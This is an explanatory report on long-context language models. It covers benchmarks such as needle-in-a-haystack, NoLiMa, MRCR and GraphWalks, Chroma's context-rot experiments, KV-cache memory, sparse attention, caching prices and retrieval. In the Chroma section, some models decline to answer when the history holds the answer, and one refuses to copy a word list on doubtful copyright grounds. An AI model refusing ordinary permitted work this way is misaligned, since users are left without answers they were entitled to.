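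In a comparison of three-billion-parameter models on the text of books, test-time training predicted the text slightly better than full attention at 128,000 tokens and processed the input 2.7 times as fast. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, a post about the same work, reports a 35-fold speed advantage at two million tokens. Test-time training takes constant time per token because the model does not search a growing KV cache.

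The same model rarely found a particular detail. When the researchers hid a pass key in 128,000 tokens of text, full attention found it 99 per cent of the time and test-time training 6 per cent. A model that kept nothing beyond its 8,000-token window found it 7 per cent of the time. The updates keep what helps to predict ordinary text and drop what looks irrelevant, so, like a summary, they can lose a detail that is needed later.

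NVIDIA accepts this limit. It compares the weights to a brain and retrieval to a notepad, which people still need for a long shopping list. The training that prepares the model was also 3.4 times slower than usual on texts of 8,000 tokens. The experiments provide little evidence on Patel's complaint, because predicting the rest of a book better is very different from becoming a better editor over six months.

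### Forgetting, inspecting and deleting

Training on new material can destroy old knowledge, because the same weights hold both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the magazine Transformer, traces it to tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Developers can limit the damage by mixing old examples with the new ones, or by freezing the model and training a small set of added weights. The article reports that added weights work for small changes but not for large new skills.

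Tandon and colleagues protect the older knowledge by updating only some layers in the last quarter of the network and placing a fixed layer beside each. Google's Nested Learning updates different parts of a model at different speeds, so that fast parts take in new information while slow ones stay steady. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably only makes a model "forget a little bit less". He also warned that when several parts of a system learn at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake.

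If a model has absorbed a customer's old address into its weights, a developer cannot simply look it up and correct or delete it, as they could in a written note. With test-time training, the developer could discard all the weight updates and have the model read the text again without the address, but this requires keeping the original text and repeating the work.

Continual learning would also make safety testing harder. The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out that a model that keeps learning after release may no longer behave as it did in its tests. A company that serves millions of people would have to decide whether to give each customer a separately changing model or let one customer's feedback affect everyone else's model.

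### Notes and frequent retraining

Some people think that models can do without lasting weight updates. Dario Amodei, for example, argues that long windows may supply most of what people learn on the job. Another version of this view relies on notes. A model with a million-token window might need half of it for each task and keep the rest for notes. At ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of notes, that space would last 50 days. In practice, most notes would go into files that the model opens when it needs them, since loading half a million tokens every time would be expensive.

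By then the developer may have released a better model, which can tidy the old notes and continue. General skills improve with each release, and knowledge of a particular customer stays in the files. MEMENTO strengthens this case by showing that even a small model can learn to write more useful notes.

Developers could also retrain more often. *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, describes models receiving extra training every week and eventually every day, partly on records of their own work, as one of its authors told Patel in a reply. He put even odds on continual learning arriving by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expects AI to speed up the research. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in his newsletter that continued scaling would give a result indistinguishable from human learning.

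Patel's objection still applies to knowledge that nobody can put into a note, and frequent retraining can teach a model that knowledge only if the records contain enough good feedback. But a new model can read its predecessor's notes on the day it is released, whereas changes to the old model's weights generally won't work in a new one. A company that had taught a model entirely through its weights would therefore have to teach the next one again.

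## Whether accuracy holds as the input grows

Both sides accept that models have made more mistakes on long inputs than on short ones, but they disagree about whether this will last. Anthropic's applied AI team expects it to, while Dario Amodei suspects that training on longer texts could fix it.

The dispute is about effective context length, which is how much a model can read before its accuracy drops. If that length matched the full window on ordinary work, nobody would need to shorten an input to keep accuracy up. It varies widely by task, and the easiest tests have suggested much longer effective lengths than the hard ones.

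### Finding one planted sentence

In November 2023 Greg Kamradt took a long document, inserted a sentence recommending a sandwich in a San Francisco park, and asked models for the best thing to do in San Francisco. He ran this needle-in-a-haystack test on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, then the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both did worse as the document grew, especially when the sentence was near the middle, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Context rot* (2025).

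Liu, Lin and colleagues had described the weakness in the middle a few months earlier, in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They gave models a question along with 10, 20 or 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position from first to last. Models tended to do best when it was near the beginning or end. When it was in the worst positions among 20 passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered less accurately than it did with no passages.

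Developers then worked on this skill. Gemini 1.5 Pro got its near-perfect score in February 2024, and Lee describes Claude 3, released a month later, as much better than its predecessors. The position of the planted sentence has also come to matter less, at least on this test. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 11 positions and found no notable difference in accuracy.

A near-perfect score on this test is weak evidence that a model can handle harder tasks, because the question usually repeats words from the sentence. In *HELM Long Context*, Mai and Attia (2025) warn that a model can accept long inputs without handling them well. They introduced a Stanford leaderboard that runs recent models through the same five tasks, because developers had mostly published results for their own models on tests they chose themselves.

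### When the question shares no words with the answer

Modarressi and colleagues, mostly at Adobe, published a harder version called NoLiMa in February 2025. The planted sentence might place a character called Yuki next door to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, since no word in the question leads to the sentence. Lee gives these results:

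| Model | Correct, short input | Correct, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82% | 22% |

Llama 4 Scout lost most of its accuracy once the input filled about a third of one per cent of its advertised ten-million-token window. Scores fell further when the question asked about Saxony instead of Dresden, because the model then also had to connect the city to its state.

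Chroma objects that 72.4 per cent of NoLiMa's questions require outside knowledge, so the test measures two abilities at once. That is a fair criticism of what the scores mean, but it doesn't explain why they fall as the input grows, because the models mostly showed they had the knowledge when the input was short.

### Near-identical requests, graphs and counting

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can tell similar passages apart. For example, a user might ask for a poem about otters eight times in a long conversation, with hundreds of other requests in between, and then ask for the third otter poem again. The model has to keep track of the poems' order to reproduce the right one. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use the version with eight matching requests as their main measure of long-context ability. The score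 reflects how closely the reply matches the correct text, so it is not quite the share of questions a model gets right.

GraphWalks requires a model to follow links. The input lists connections between points, for instance A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, and the model might have to name every point two steps from A. The answer is D and E. In the real test the names are strings of random characters and the list can run to a million tokens. The score, called F1, combines the share of the model's named points that are correct (P) with the share of the correct points that it named (R):

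F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A model that answers "D and F" gets half of each, and so an F1 of 0.5, usually written as 50.

Oolong, the hardest of these tests for most models, requires a model to use nearly every line of the input. For example, a model might be given several thousand dated film reviews without ratings and asked whether March had more favourable reviews than April. It must judge each review, note its date and keep count. GPT-5 did badly on Oolong in experiments by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, even though the input fitted in its context window.

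In GraphWalks and Oolong, a longer input also means a larger graph or more entries to count. A lower score on longer inputs may therefore mean that the model handles long text badly, or only that it has more work to do.

### Chroma's experiments with 18 models

To isolate the effect of input length, Chroma researchers Kelly Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber kept each question the same and changed only the amount of other text around it. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, at eight input lengths. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it stands to gain if developers distrust long inputs, but it published its code so others can repeat the tests.

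In one set of trials, the researchers inserted a sentence into a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham. The question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the answer was to write every week. The researchers wrote eight versions of the answer, some worded much like the question and others only loosely related to it. When the input was short, the better models found even the loosely related versions. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for those versions than for the close matches. Since the question and answer had not changed, the extra text must have caused the fall.

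They then added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong, such as a college professor's advice to write every day or a high school classmate's advice. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and their effect became more uneven as the input grew. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 often failed by replying that they could find no answer, while OpenAI's models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer.

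More surprisingly, all 18 models did better on average when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. One would expect an odd sentence to be easier to spot in a well-ordered essay. Chroma doesn't know why the models did better. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the usual haystack of unrelated essays may make the task easier than it would be with real contracts and codebases, which are more coherent.

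The topic of the surrounding text had a less consistent effect. In the essays, models found a planted sentence more easily when it was on an unrelated topic. In a collection of research papers, whether the sentence matched the topic made hardly any difference. The researchers did not generalise from these two topics.

### Chat histories and repeated words

A further experiment, closer to ordinary use, took 306 questions from LongMemEval, a set of questions about a user's past chats. In one condition the model received the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and in the other only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every family of models did clearly better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering raised both scores but did not close the gap.

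The Claude models had the widest gap, mostly because they declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, said the history gave no dates for a gardening workshop or for planting tomatoes, although it gave both. In some uses, declining to answer is less harmful than giving a wrong answer, but both count as failures on this test.

This comparison sets an upper limit on what choosing the right text could achieve, because people who already knew the answers picked the 300 tokens. A real search or summary would miss some of those tokens, as the retrieval systems in earlier tests did, and lose part of the advantage.

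In the last experiment, models copied out a list of repeated words with one odd word in it, such as "apple" over and over with a single "apples". The lists ran from 25 words to 10,000. Every model's copy became less accurate as the list grew, and models placed the odd word correctly more often when it came near the start. From about 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B sometimes produced unrelated text, such as a statement that it needed to chill out and perhaps go to the beach. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced random text on lists of only 500 to 750 words. Claude Opus 4 refused 2.89 per cent of the time, once on the grounds that copying "San Francisco" might reproduce copyrighted material.

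The experiment is good evidence that a model can fail on length alone, because the task involved no reasoning and the lists were tiny compared with the models' windows. But it is poor evidence of how often that happens in useful work. The reply was as long as the input, so an early slip in the copy could throw off everything after it, and repeating a word 10,000 times has no practical use.

### How fast the limit moved

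Nearly all the models in these experiments are now more than a year old, and accuracy on long inputs was changing quickly even then. Epoch AI estimates the input length at which each model's accuracy drops to 80 per cent on two long-context tests. For the leading models, that length rose more than 250-fold in the nine months to mid-2025. A few of its estimates show how little they had to do with the advertised window:

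| Model | Date of version | Advertised window | Length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,900 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 460 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1 million | 2,400 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,900 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 876,900 |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 within two days of each other. Although o3 has the smaller context window, it stayed accurate over inputs about fifty times as long, and a likely reason is that it reasons at length before answering. The estimated input length over which some other models stay accurate also rose several-fold in runs that seem to have allowed more reasoning. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 18,400 tokens to 141,900.

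The exact growth rate is less certain than the direction. The best result from any single model rose about 128-fold between September 2024 and June 2025, so the 250-fold figure presumably comes from a trend line through several models. Most of the final part of the increase depends on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI also lists two results for that model under the same version date, 25 March, one at 122,500 tokens and the other at 13,600. A ninefold difference between what look like two runs of the same model suggests the measurements are very noisy.

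On other tasks, accuracy held only up to shorter lengths. nrehiew's *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability* found that, in a code-editing test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 stayed accurate up to 128,000 tokens, the longest input tested. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed accurate up to a length between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, and Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 up to less than 32,000.

Lee doubted in November 2025 that the progress could continue much longer. He expected attention to become the obstacle and thought engineers might have to rethink how language models work. He also argued that days of professional work would need more tokens and harder reasoning than any planted-sentence test, and both of these made scores fall.

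Four months later Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3 per cent on the second version of MRCR at a million tokens, compared with 18.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Opus is the more expensive line, so some of the gain may come from comparing a larger model with a smaller one. Even so, a gain this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that models were close to a ceiling.

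Not every model with a million-token window had made the same progress. Alderson noted from a chart that Anthropic published with the score that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined quickly beyond 256,000 tokens and struggled to pass 50 per cent at a million. Anthropic, an interested party, chose the test and drew the chart, but a gap of nearly 30 points is hard to attribute to presentation.

### Scores at a million tokens in mid-2026

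In June 2026 Anthropic reported GraphWalks scores for Claude Mythos 5, which Agentpedia lists alongside those of the earlier Opus 4.8. On tasks that required searching outwards from a starting point, Mythos 5's score fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, while Opus 4.8's fell from 85.9 to 68.1. According to jc-aiwiki, Mythos 5 ran at its highest reasoning effort and its results are averages of five trials.

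The newer model was better at both lengths and lost less between them, about 12 points against 18. Part of the 12-point loss may come from the larger graph. On another GraphWalks task, finding the nodes that link directly to a given node, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. It can evidently read a million tokens of dense, meaningless text, but it has trouble when each step depends on what it found in the one before.

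This matches the older tests, in which finding planted sentences stopped being difficult but answering indirect questions and counting remained hard. It also means both sides of the dispute are partly right. Training has done what Amodei said it could for simple recall, and Anthropic's own team plausibly argues that a smaller input still helps with more complex work.

By September Anthropic had changed how it measured long-context ability. The long-context section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has one test, ProgramBench, and omits MRCR and GraphWalks. In ProgramBench, an agent receives a finished program and its documentation and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The tasks range from small command-line tools to large systems such as the SQLite database. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6 per cent of the hidden checks, against 86.3 for Fable 5 and 85.4 for Opus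 5. Some sessions filled the whole million-token window.

ProgramBench imitates real work better than a haystack test does, because the agent has to deal with its own earlier reading and mistakes. It is less useful for judging whether accuracy holds as the input grows, because Anthropic does not break down each model's overall score by how full the window was. Even a breakdown would be hard to interpret, since sessions that run to a million tokens probably involve the most difficult programs.

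The same document reports that an agent able to start sub-agents scored higher than a single agent. That could mean that several shorter inputs work better than one long one, but the sub-agents also used more tokens in total, which usually helps.

### An agent's own history

Most tests surround a clean answer with irrelevant text, but an agent's history is usually messier. After a few hours of programming, it may hold four versions of the same file, two mistaken theories about a bug, and test results from before the latest change. Almost all of it relates to the task, so in Chroma's terms it is full of distractors. These are probably more convincing than the ones in Chroma's tests, because each was true or seemed true when the agent recorded it.

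An older test, Latent List, gives some idea of the effect. A model carries out a fixed number of operations on a list while the input is padded with other material. Chroma notes that padding with operations that cancel each other out hurt accuracy more than padding with simple print commands. An agent that edits a file and then reverses the edit leaves this kind of cancelling pair in its history.

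The usual tests also end after one question, while an agent makes hundreds of decisions, many of which depend on something it read earlier. If an agent recalls each needed detail correctly 99 per cent of the time, a task requires 100 of them, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The real odds are better because agents often notice and repair their mistakes, but a recall score of 99 per cent is much less reassuring for a long task than for a single question.

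These tests also don't measure whether a model still follows an instruction it received 800,000 tokens earlier. Finding an instruction when asked about it is a different skill from applying it unprompted.

In June 2026 Anthropic made a broader claim about long tasks, writing that Claude Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens". That is more than its context window holds, so the model must have relied on notes or compaction for some of that work. In the card game Slay the Spire, access to memory files improved Fable 5's play three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. One game is thin evidence that stronger models benefit more from external memory rather than needing it less.

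### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing experiment would start with records of real agent sessions and stop each one at a point where a specific task remains. The researchers would keep the material relevant to that task fixed and vary the amount of older history from, say, 50,000 tokens to 950,000. At each length, the same model would attempt the task with the full history, with a version compacted by an ordinary harness, and with only the parts chosen by someone who knew the solution.

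If a model given the full history did as well at every length as one given only the hand-picked parts, context rot would no longer be a reason to manage the window, whatever the planted-sentence scores. If it did worse than a model given the compacted version, engineers would be right to compact early for accuracy as well as cost. If its accuracy fell between the two, long inputs would do some harm but compaction would do more, and the best policy for accuracy would be to leave the history alone until it no longer fits.

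The answer would probably differ by task. The GraphWalks results suggest that an agent that only looks something up would gain little from a shorter input, while one that combines many earlier findings would gain more. The experiment would also have to be repeated on each new generation of models, preferably by researchers who sell neither the models nor the retrieval software. If the gap shrank with every release, that would favour Amodei's explanation, but if it stayed the same size while scores on simpler tests kept rising, that would favour the view of Anthropic's applied AI team.

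## What it costs to keep everything in the window

Long inputs would cost more than short ones even if models read both equally accurately. They take a lot of memory and computation, and providers pass that cost on in their prices. Costs and prices have fallen so far since 2022 that keeping a whole history is now affordable for some tasks, though still wasteful for others.

### The memory that a million tokens take up

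A long input burdens a provider's chips twice, first when they read it and then while they hold its KV cache in memory as the model writes its reply. The size of that cache in bytes is

layers × stored heads × head size × 2 × bytes per number × tokens.

A model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer runs many attention units, or heads, side by side, and each head makes its own key and value for every token. The head size is how many numbers a key or value contains, and the factor of 2 accounts for storing both.

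three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), a post by the software company's co-founder Ximo Guanter, starts from the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, released in February 2023. It had 80 layers and 64 heads, with 128 numbers in each key or value and two bytes per number:

80 × 64 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 2,621,440 bytes per token.

LLaMA's window of 2,048 tokens needed about 5 gigabytes of memory. A window of a million tokens would have needed 2.6 terabytes, so a single conversation would have filled 33 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, before counting the model's weights.

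Until 2022, the table of attention scores was a bigger problem than the cache. Standard software computed a score for every pair of tokens and held the whole table in memory while it worked on a layer. For a million tokens and 64 heads, at two bytes a score, that table takes up 128 terabytes. FlashAttention, a method published in 2022, computes the scores one small block at a time, adds each block's contribution to the result and then discards the block. It gives the same result with the same number of comparisons, but never stores the full table.

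### How the cache shrank

Once the table was gone, the cache set the limit. A post on three.dev tracks the cache's size across successive models. The post counts partly in units of 1,024, so its figure for LLaMA is 2.5 terabytes, while the formula gives 2.6.

| Change | Model | Memory for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention with the full score table | LLaMA 65B (2023) | 130.5 TB |
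| FlashAttention | LLaMA 65B (2023) | 2.5 TB |
| Keys and values shared between heads | Llama 2 70B (2023) | 320 GB |
| One short shared list per token and layer | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 68.6 GB |
| One byte per number instead of two | DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 46.9 GB |
| Several tokens merged into one entry | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 3.4 GB |
| Entries shared between layers, half a byte per number | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 0.89 GB |

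These models differ in size, so the table shows what was in use and doesn't measure each technique on its own.

Llama 2 still used 64 sets of queries but stored only eight sets of keys and values, each shared by eight heads, which makes the formula's result eight times smaller. DeepSeek-V3 went further and stored one compressed list of numbers per token in each layer, from which the model computes the keys and values for every head. Moving from two bytes per number to one should then have halved the cache, but it shrank by only about a third because V3.2 also began storing extra keys for a new search step.

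### Attention that searches first

Sparse attention is based on that search step, and compares each new token closely with only a small part of the earlier text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a network that alternates between two kinds of layer.

In the first kind of layer, the model merges the entries of every four neighbouring tokens into one. A lightweight indexer scores each merged entry using keys of 128 numbers, stored at half a byte each. The model then runs normal attention on only the highest-scoring entries, 512 of them in V4-Flash and 1,024 in the larger V4-Pro. In the other kind of layer, the model merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the merged entries, about 7,800 for a million tokens. Both kinds also keep the latest 128 tokens unmerged, because recent text usually matters most.

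At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computing per token that V3.2 needed and 10 per cent of the cache. V4-Flash needs 10 per cent of the computing and 7 per cent of the cache. DeepSeek also says the V4 cache is about 2 per cent of the size it would be under a common older design with eight stored heads. The formula supports this, giving 176,128 bytes per token for a 43-layer model like V4-Flash under the older design and about 3,500 with V4-Flash's published settings.

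*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a cache of 890 bytes per token, and calculating it from the paper's settings gives exactly the same figure. Only four of the model's 40 layers store entries that cover the whole text, and the rest reuse them. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry holds 512 numbers for attention and 128 for the indexer, at half a byte each, and takes 356 bytes with the scaling factors this format requires. An 80-gigabyte chip with nothing else on it could hold the caches of about 90 conversations of a million tokens each.

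V4.1-Flash also needs less computation to read text. To store the long-range entries, it runs only its first 20 layers on most of the prompt, which nearly halves the work. When it writes, the first searching layer in the upper half of the network picks up to 16,384 candidates, and later layers search only those. The work per written token therefore rises by only a quarter when the input grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

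These savings lose some detail, because a merged entry blends several tokens and the indexer can miss one that matters. The process resembles retrieval, except that the model searches again for every token it writes, while a retrieval program usually searches once per question. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with long inputs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is a fairly weak comparison, since its scores were among those that dropped quickly beyond 256,000 tokens in Anthropic's chart. Attention that takes less compute may still help accuracy indirectly, by making it more practical to train on long sequences. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on sequences of up to a million tokens for the last 11 trillion of its 45 trillion training tokens, and Dario Amodei expects this kind of training to help.

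Other researchers are looking for even larger savings. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) proposes a method with "logarithmic cost". If the work grew with the logarithm of the input's length, it would only double as the input went from a thousand tokens to a million. Subquadratic has reported its own results for 12 million tokens, but customers can't yet tell from them what they would pay to process that much text in ordinary use or how well the model would work with it.

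### The price of a 200-call session

Customers pay these costs through a price per token, and they pay for the same tokens again on every call. In *A model remembers nothing* (2026), the developer Alena Batitskaia reports that a long session with Claude Code cost much more than a short one, even though her last questions were as brief as her first.

Suppose an agent adds 5,000 tokens to its history with each call and makes 200 calls. The first call reads 5,000 tokens, the second 10,000 and the last a million. In total the model reads

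5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 100.5 million tokens.

Anthropic's *Claude Platform* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, so the reading would cost $804.

A second agent does the same work but compacts its history to 20,000 tokens whenever the input reaches 200,000. This happens after call 40 and then every 36 calls, five times in total. Its calls read 21.3 million tokens, which costs $170. The compactions add about $12, since each one reads 200,000 tokens and, if the model writes the whole new history itself, outputs 20,000 tokens at $40 per million. Compaction cuts the bill from $804 to $182. These totals exclude ordinary replies, which cost the same for both agents.

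Few developers would pay either price, because prompt caching lets the provider reuse work from one call to the next. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read text from the KV cache. Writing new text to the cache costs $10 per million, a quarter more than ordinary input, and the text stays there for five minutes after its last use. Storing it for an hour costs $16 per million, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026).

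With caching, the agent that keeps everything writes one million new tokens to the cache over the session for $10 and reads 99.5 million from it for $19.90. The total of $29.90 is 96 per cent below the uncached price, close to the maximum saving of about 97 per cent that Anthropic advertises.

Compaction saves less here because it breaks the cached prefix. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) points out that DeepSeek's merged entries are also valid only for the prefix that produced them. After each compaction, the agent has to write its 20,000-token replacement history to the cache as new text.

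| Claude Fable 5.2, 200 calls | Keep everything | Compact at 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No caching | $804 | $182 |
| New text written to the cache | $10.00 | $11.00 |
| Text read from the cache | $19.90 | $4.04 |
| Compaction calls, cached | none | $4.20 |
| Total with caching | $29.90 | $19.24 |

Caching shrinks the cost gap between the two agents from about $620 to less than $11, but it also means compaction takes longer to pay for itself. Without caching, a compaction at 200,000 tokens pays for itself within two calls. With caching, it costs $1.04 and saves 3.6 cents per call, so it takes 29 calls. The fifth compaction in the example loses money because it comes only 16 calls before the end.

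A cheaper model could write the summaries. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* suggests using Haiku for compaction. At Haiku's prices, the five compaction calls would cost $0.75 instead of $4.20, even though Haiku can't use Fable's cache. The saving matters little if the weaker model leaves out something the agent needs.

The low price of cached reads is recent. In October 2025 Anthropic charged a tenth of the input price for them, and for Fable 5.2 it charges a fortieth. At the old ratio, keeping everything in the window would cost about $90 and compacting about $32.

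Pauses raise costs because the cache expires if a user leaves for longer than five minutes, and the next call is then billed at the write price for the whole history. Ten such pauses spread evenly over the session would add about $49 to the cost of the agent that keeps everything and about $10 to the cost of the one that compacts. Claude Code's idle compaction avoids most of this cost.

### Surcharges on long inputs

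The price of a long prompt depends heavily on the provider. Until March 2026 Anthropic charged up to twice the normal rate for requests above 200,000 tokens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic drops the surcharge for million token context windows*. Google did the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's surcharge for GPT-5.4 started at 272,000 tokens, as Willison (2026) noted on 13 March, the day Anthropic dropped its surcharge. Anthropic later brought one back for its cheapest model, Haiku 5.5, which costs five times as much per token, for both input and output, when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens.

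OpenAI has kept its surcharge on long prompts. GPT-6 Astra normally costs $10 per million input tokens, or $1 if they are cached. An uncached prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, but one of 273,000 tokens costs $5.46 because the surcharge doubles the rate for the whole request.

The 200-call session doesn't quite fit on GPT-6 Astra, which accepts at most 922,000 input tokens, so the calculations below stop at call 184. Google Cloud lists no separate rate for long inputs to Gemini 4 Argon. From December 2026 it charges $4 per million new input tokens, $0.20 per million cached input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

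| Model, with caching | Calls | Keep everything | Compact at 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 200 | $23.90 | $10.64 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 200 | $29.90 | $19.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 184 | $181 | $37 |

On Fable, keeping everything in the window costs about 50% more than compacting. On GPT-6 Astra, it costs almost five times as much as compacting, mostly because a cached token in a long request costs ten times as much as on Fable. For the same task, a developer could reasonably keep everything on Fable and compact on GPT-6 Astra.

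The calculation for Argon leaves out any charge for storing the cache. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google charges $4.50 an hour to store a million tokens, about as much as it charges to read them from the cache 11 times at that model's long-input rate.

A flat price per token suits a design like DeepSeek's, in which the computation per output token hardly grows with the length of the input. With standard attention, a provider that charges a flat price loses more on each call as the history gets longer, unless short requests make up the difference. Anthropic hasn't published how its models handle long inputs, so its flat price could reflect more efficient attention, a wish to win customers, or both.

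### Waiting for the first word

Longer inputs also take longer to process, which delays the start of the reply. Caching avoids most of this processing. Anthropic says caching cuts the delay by about 60 per cent for long prompts, and the saved cache in Chan and colleagues' experiment cut it by much more.

Published timings for the newest models rarely isolate the time spent processing the prompt. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports 231.55 seconds to the first token of the answer at the highest effort setting. Most of that is probably reasoning, since the model writes about 103 tokens a second and could produce about 24,000 in that time.

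At the same speed, writing a 20,000-token replacement history would take over three minutes, so the five compactions in the example would add about 16 minutes to the session. While the cache is warm, the agent that keeps everything is probably both faster and more expensive than the one that compacts.

### When keeping everything would become ordinary

Keeping everything in the window could already be worth the money for a single valuable task on Fable or Argon, since the extra $11 or $13 is small next to several hours of a programmer's pay. But a company that runs a thousand such sessions a day would pay over $10,000 more each day to avoid compacting. Agents also use far more input than output. In its tests of Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis counted 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens, about 100 to one. At list prices, that input would cost $226,000 uncached and under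 $6,000 if all of it came from the cache.

In the 200-call example, keeping everything would be cheaper only if the price of cached reading on Fable fell from $0.20 per million tokens to about $0.06. If Haiku wrote the summaries, the price would have to fall to about $0.02.

At today's prices, a longer window would widen the cost gap between keeping everything and compacting, because the number of tokens reread by an agent that keeps everything grows with the square of the number of calls. If Fable had a ten-million-token window and the agent made 2,000 calls, keeping everything would cost about $2,100 even with perfect caching, while compacting at 200,000 tokens would cost about $200. To offset this, the price of cached reading would have to keep falling as windows grew, or providers would have to charge for it differently, perhaps by charging once for reading the text and adding a small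 ongoing fee for storing it.

DeepSeek's design comes closest to supporting such a price. The company keeps V4.1-Flash's long-range cache on disk for at least 72 hours. At 890 bytes per token, the cache for ten million tokens would take only 8.9 gigabytes. But four layers still scan the whole text for each token the model writes, and servers must move the stored cache from disk to the chips whenever a user returns to an old conversation. DeepSeek describes the bandwidth for this as one of the main limits on cheaper service. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still charge for every cached token on every call.

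## Whether to read a long document whole or retrieve parts of it

An agent keeps rereading its own history because it cannot tell what the next step will need. A book, a set of contracts or a codebase is an easier case, because a program can use the question to decide how much to read. There are four main ways to do this:

- Put the whole text in the window.
- Cut the text into passages in advance, index them, and give the model the few that best match each question. Many indexes store embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning. Others store its words.
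- Let an agent search the files with ordinary commands, such as grep, which finds exact words or patterns, and open whatever looks useful. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) calls this "direct corpus interaction", because the agent works on the raw text without an index.
- Have a model summarise the text in pieces and merge the summaries.

### What the early comparisons found

*Retrieval meets Long Context Large Language Models*, published in 2023 by a team at NVIDIA led by Peng Xu, found that a model with a 4,000-token window and simple retrieval did about as well on long texts as one whose window the team had extended to 16,000 tokens. Retrieval also helped the models with longer windows.

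Google researchers led by Zhuowan Li made a similar comparison in 2024. According to *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026), they found that reading everything performed better when resources permitted, while retrieval cost less. Li's team then combined the two methods by first giving the model a few retrieved passages. If the model reported that these were not enough to answer the question, it read the whole text. According to *RAGSmith* (2025), this kind of routing comes close to the quality of a full read at a much lower cost.

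Later studies contradicted one another, perhaps partly because they used different kinds of questions. The review *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) recommends reading everything when the evidence is spread evenly through the texts, and retrieving when it is sparse and the search is accurate. Newer experiments mostly fit that rule, but their results also depend a good deal on the model.

### One stated fact

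If someone asks what interest rate a loan agreement sets, one sentence may hold the answer. Retrieval ought to do well on such questions.

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on PDFs such as financial reports, manuals and research papers. People wrote the questions and marked the pages that supported each answer. Excluding questions about one-page charts, 85 per cent of the questions had their supporting evidence on a single page. The researchers gave models only the supporting pages, the three pages that a search ranked highest, or all the pages. Scores are percentages, with half marks for partly correct answers.

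| Model | Correct pages | Three retrieved pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B (Meta) | 73.9 | 66.4 | 53.2 |

The strongest models did better with all the pages than with three, and the weaker ones did worse. In the all-pages setting, the program sent documents of more than eight pages in batches and then had the model combine its findings, so this setting also resembles summarising in pieces. The averages include the chart questions, for which every setting supplied the same page, so they probably understate the differences between settings on long documents.

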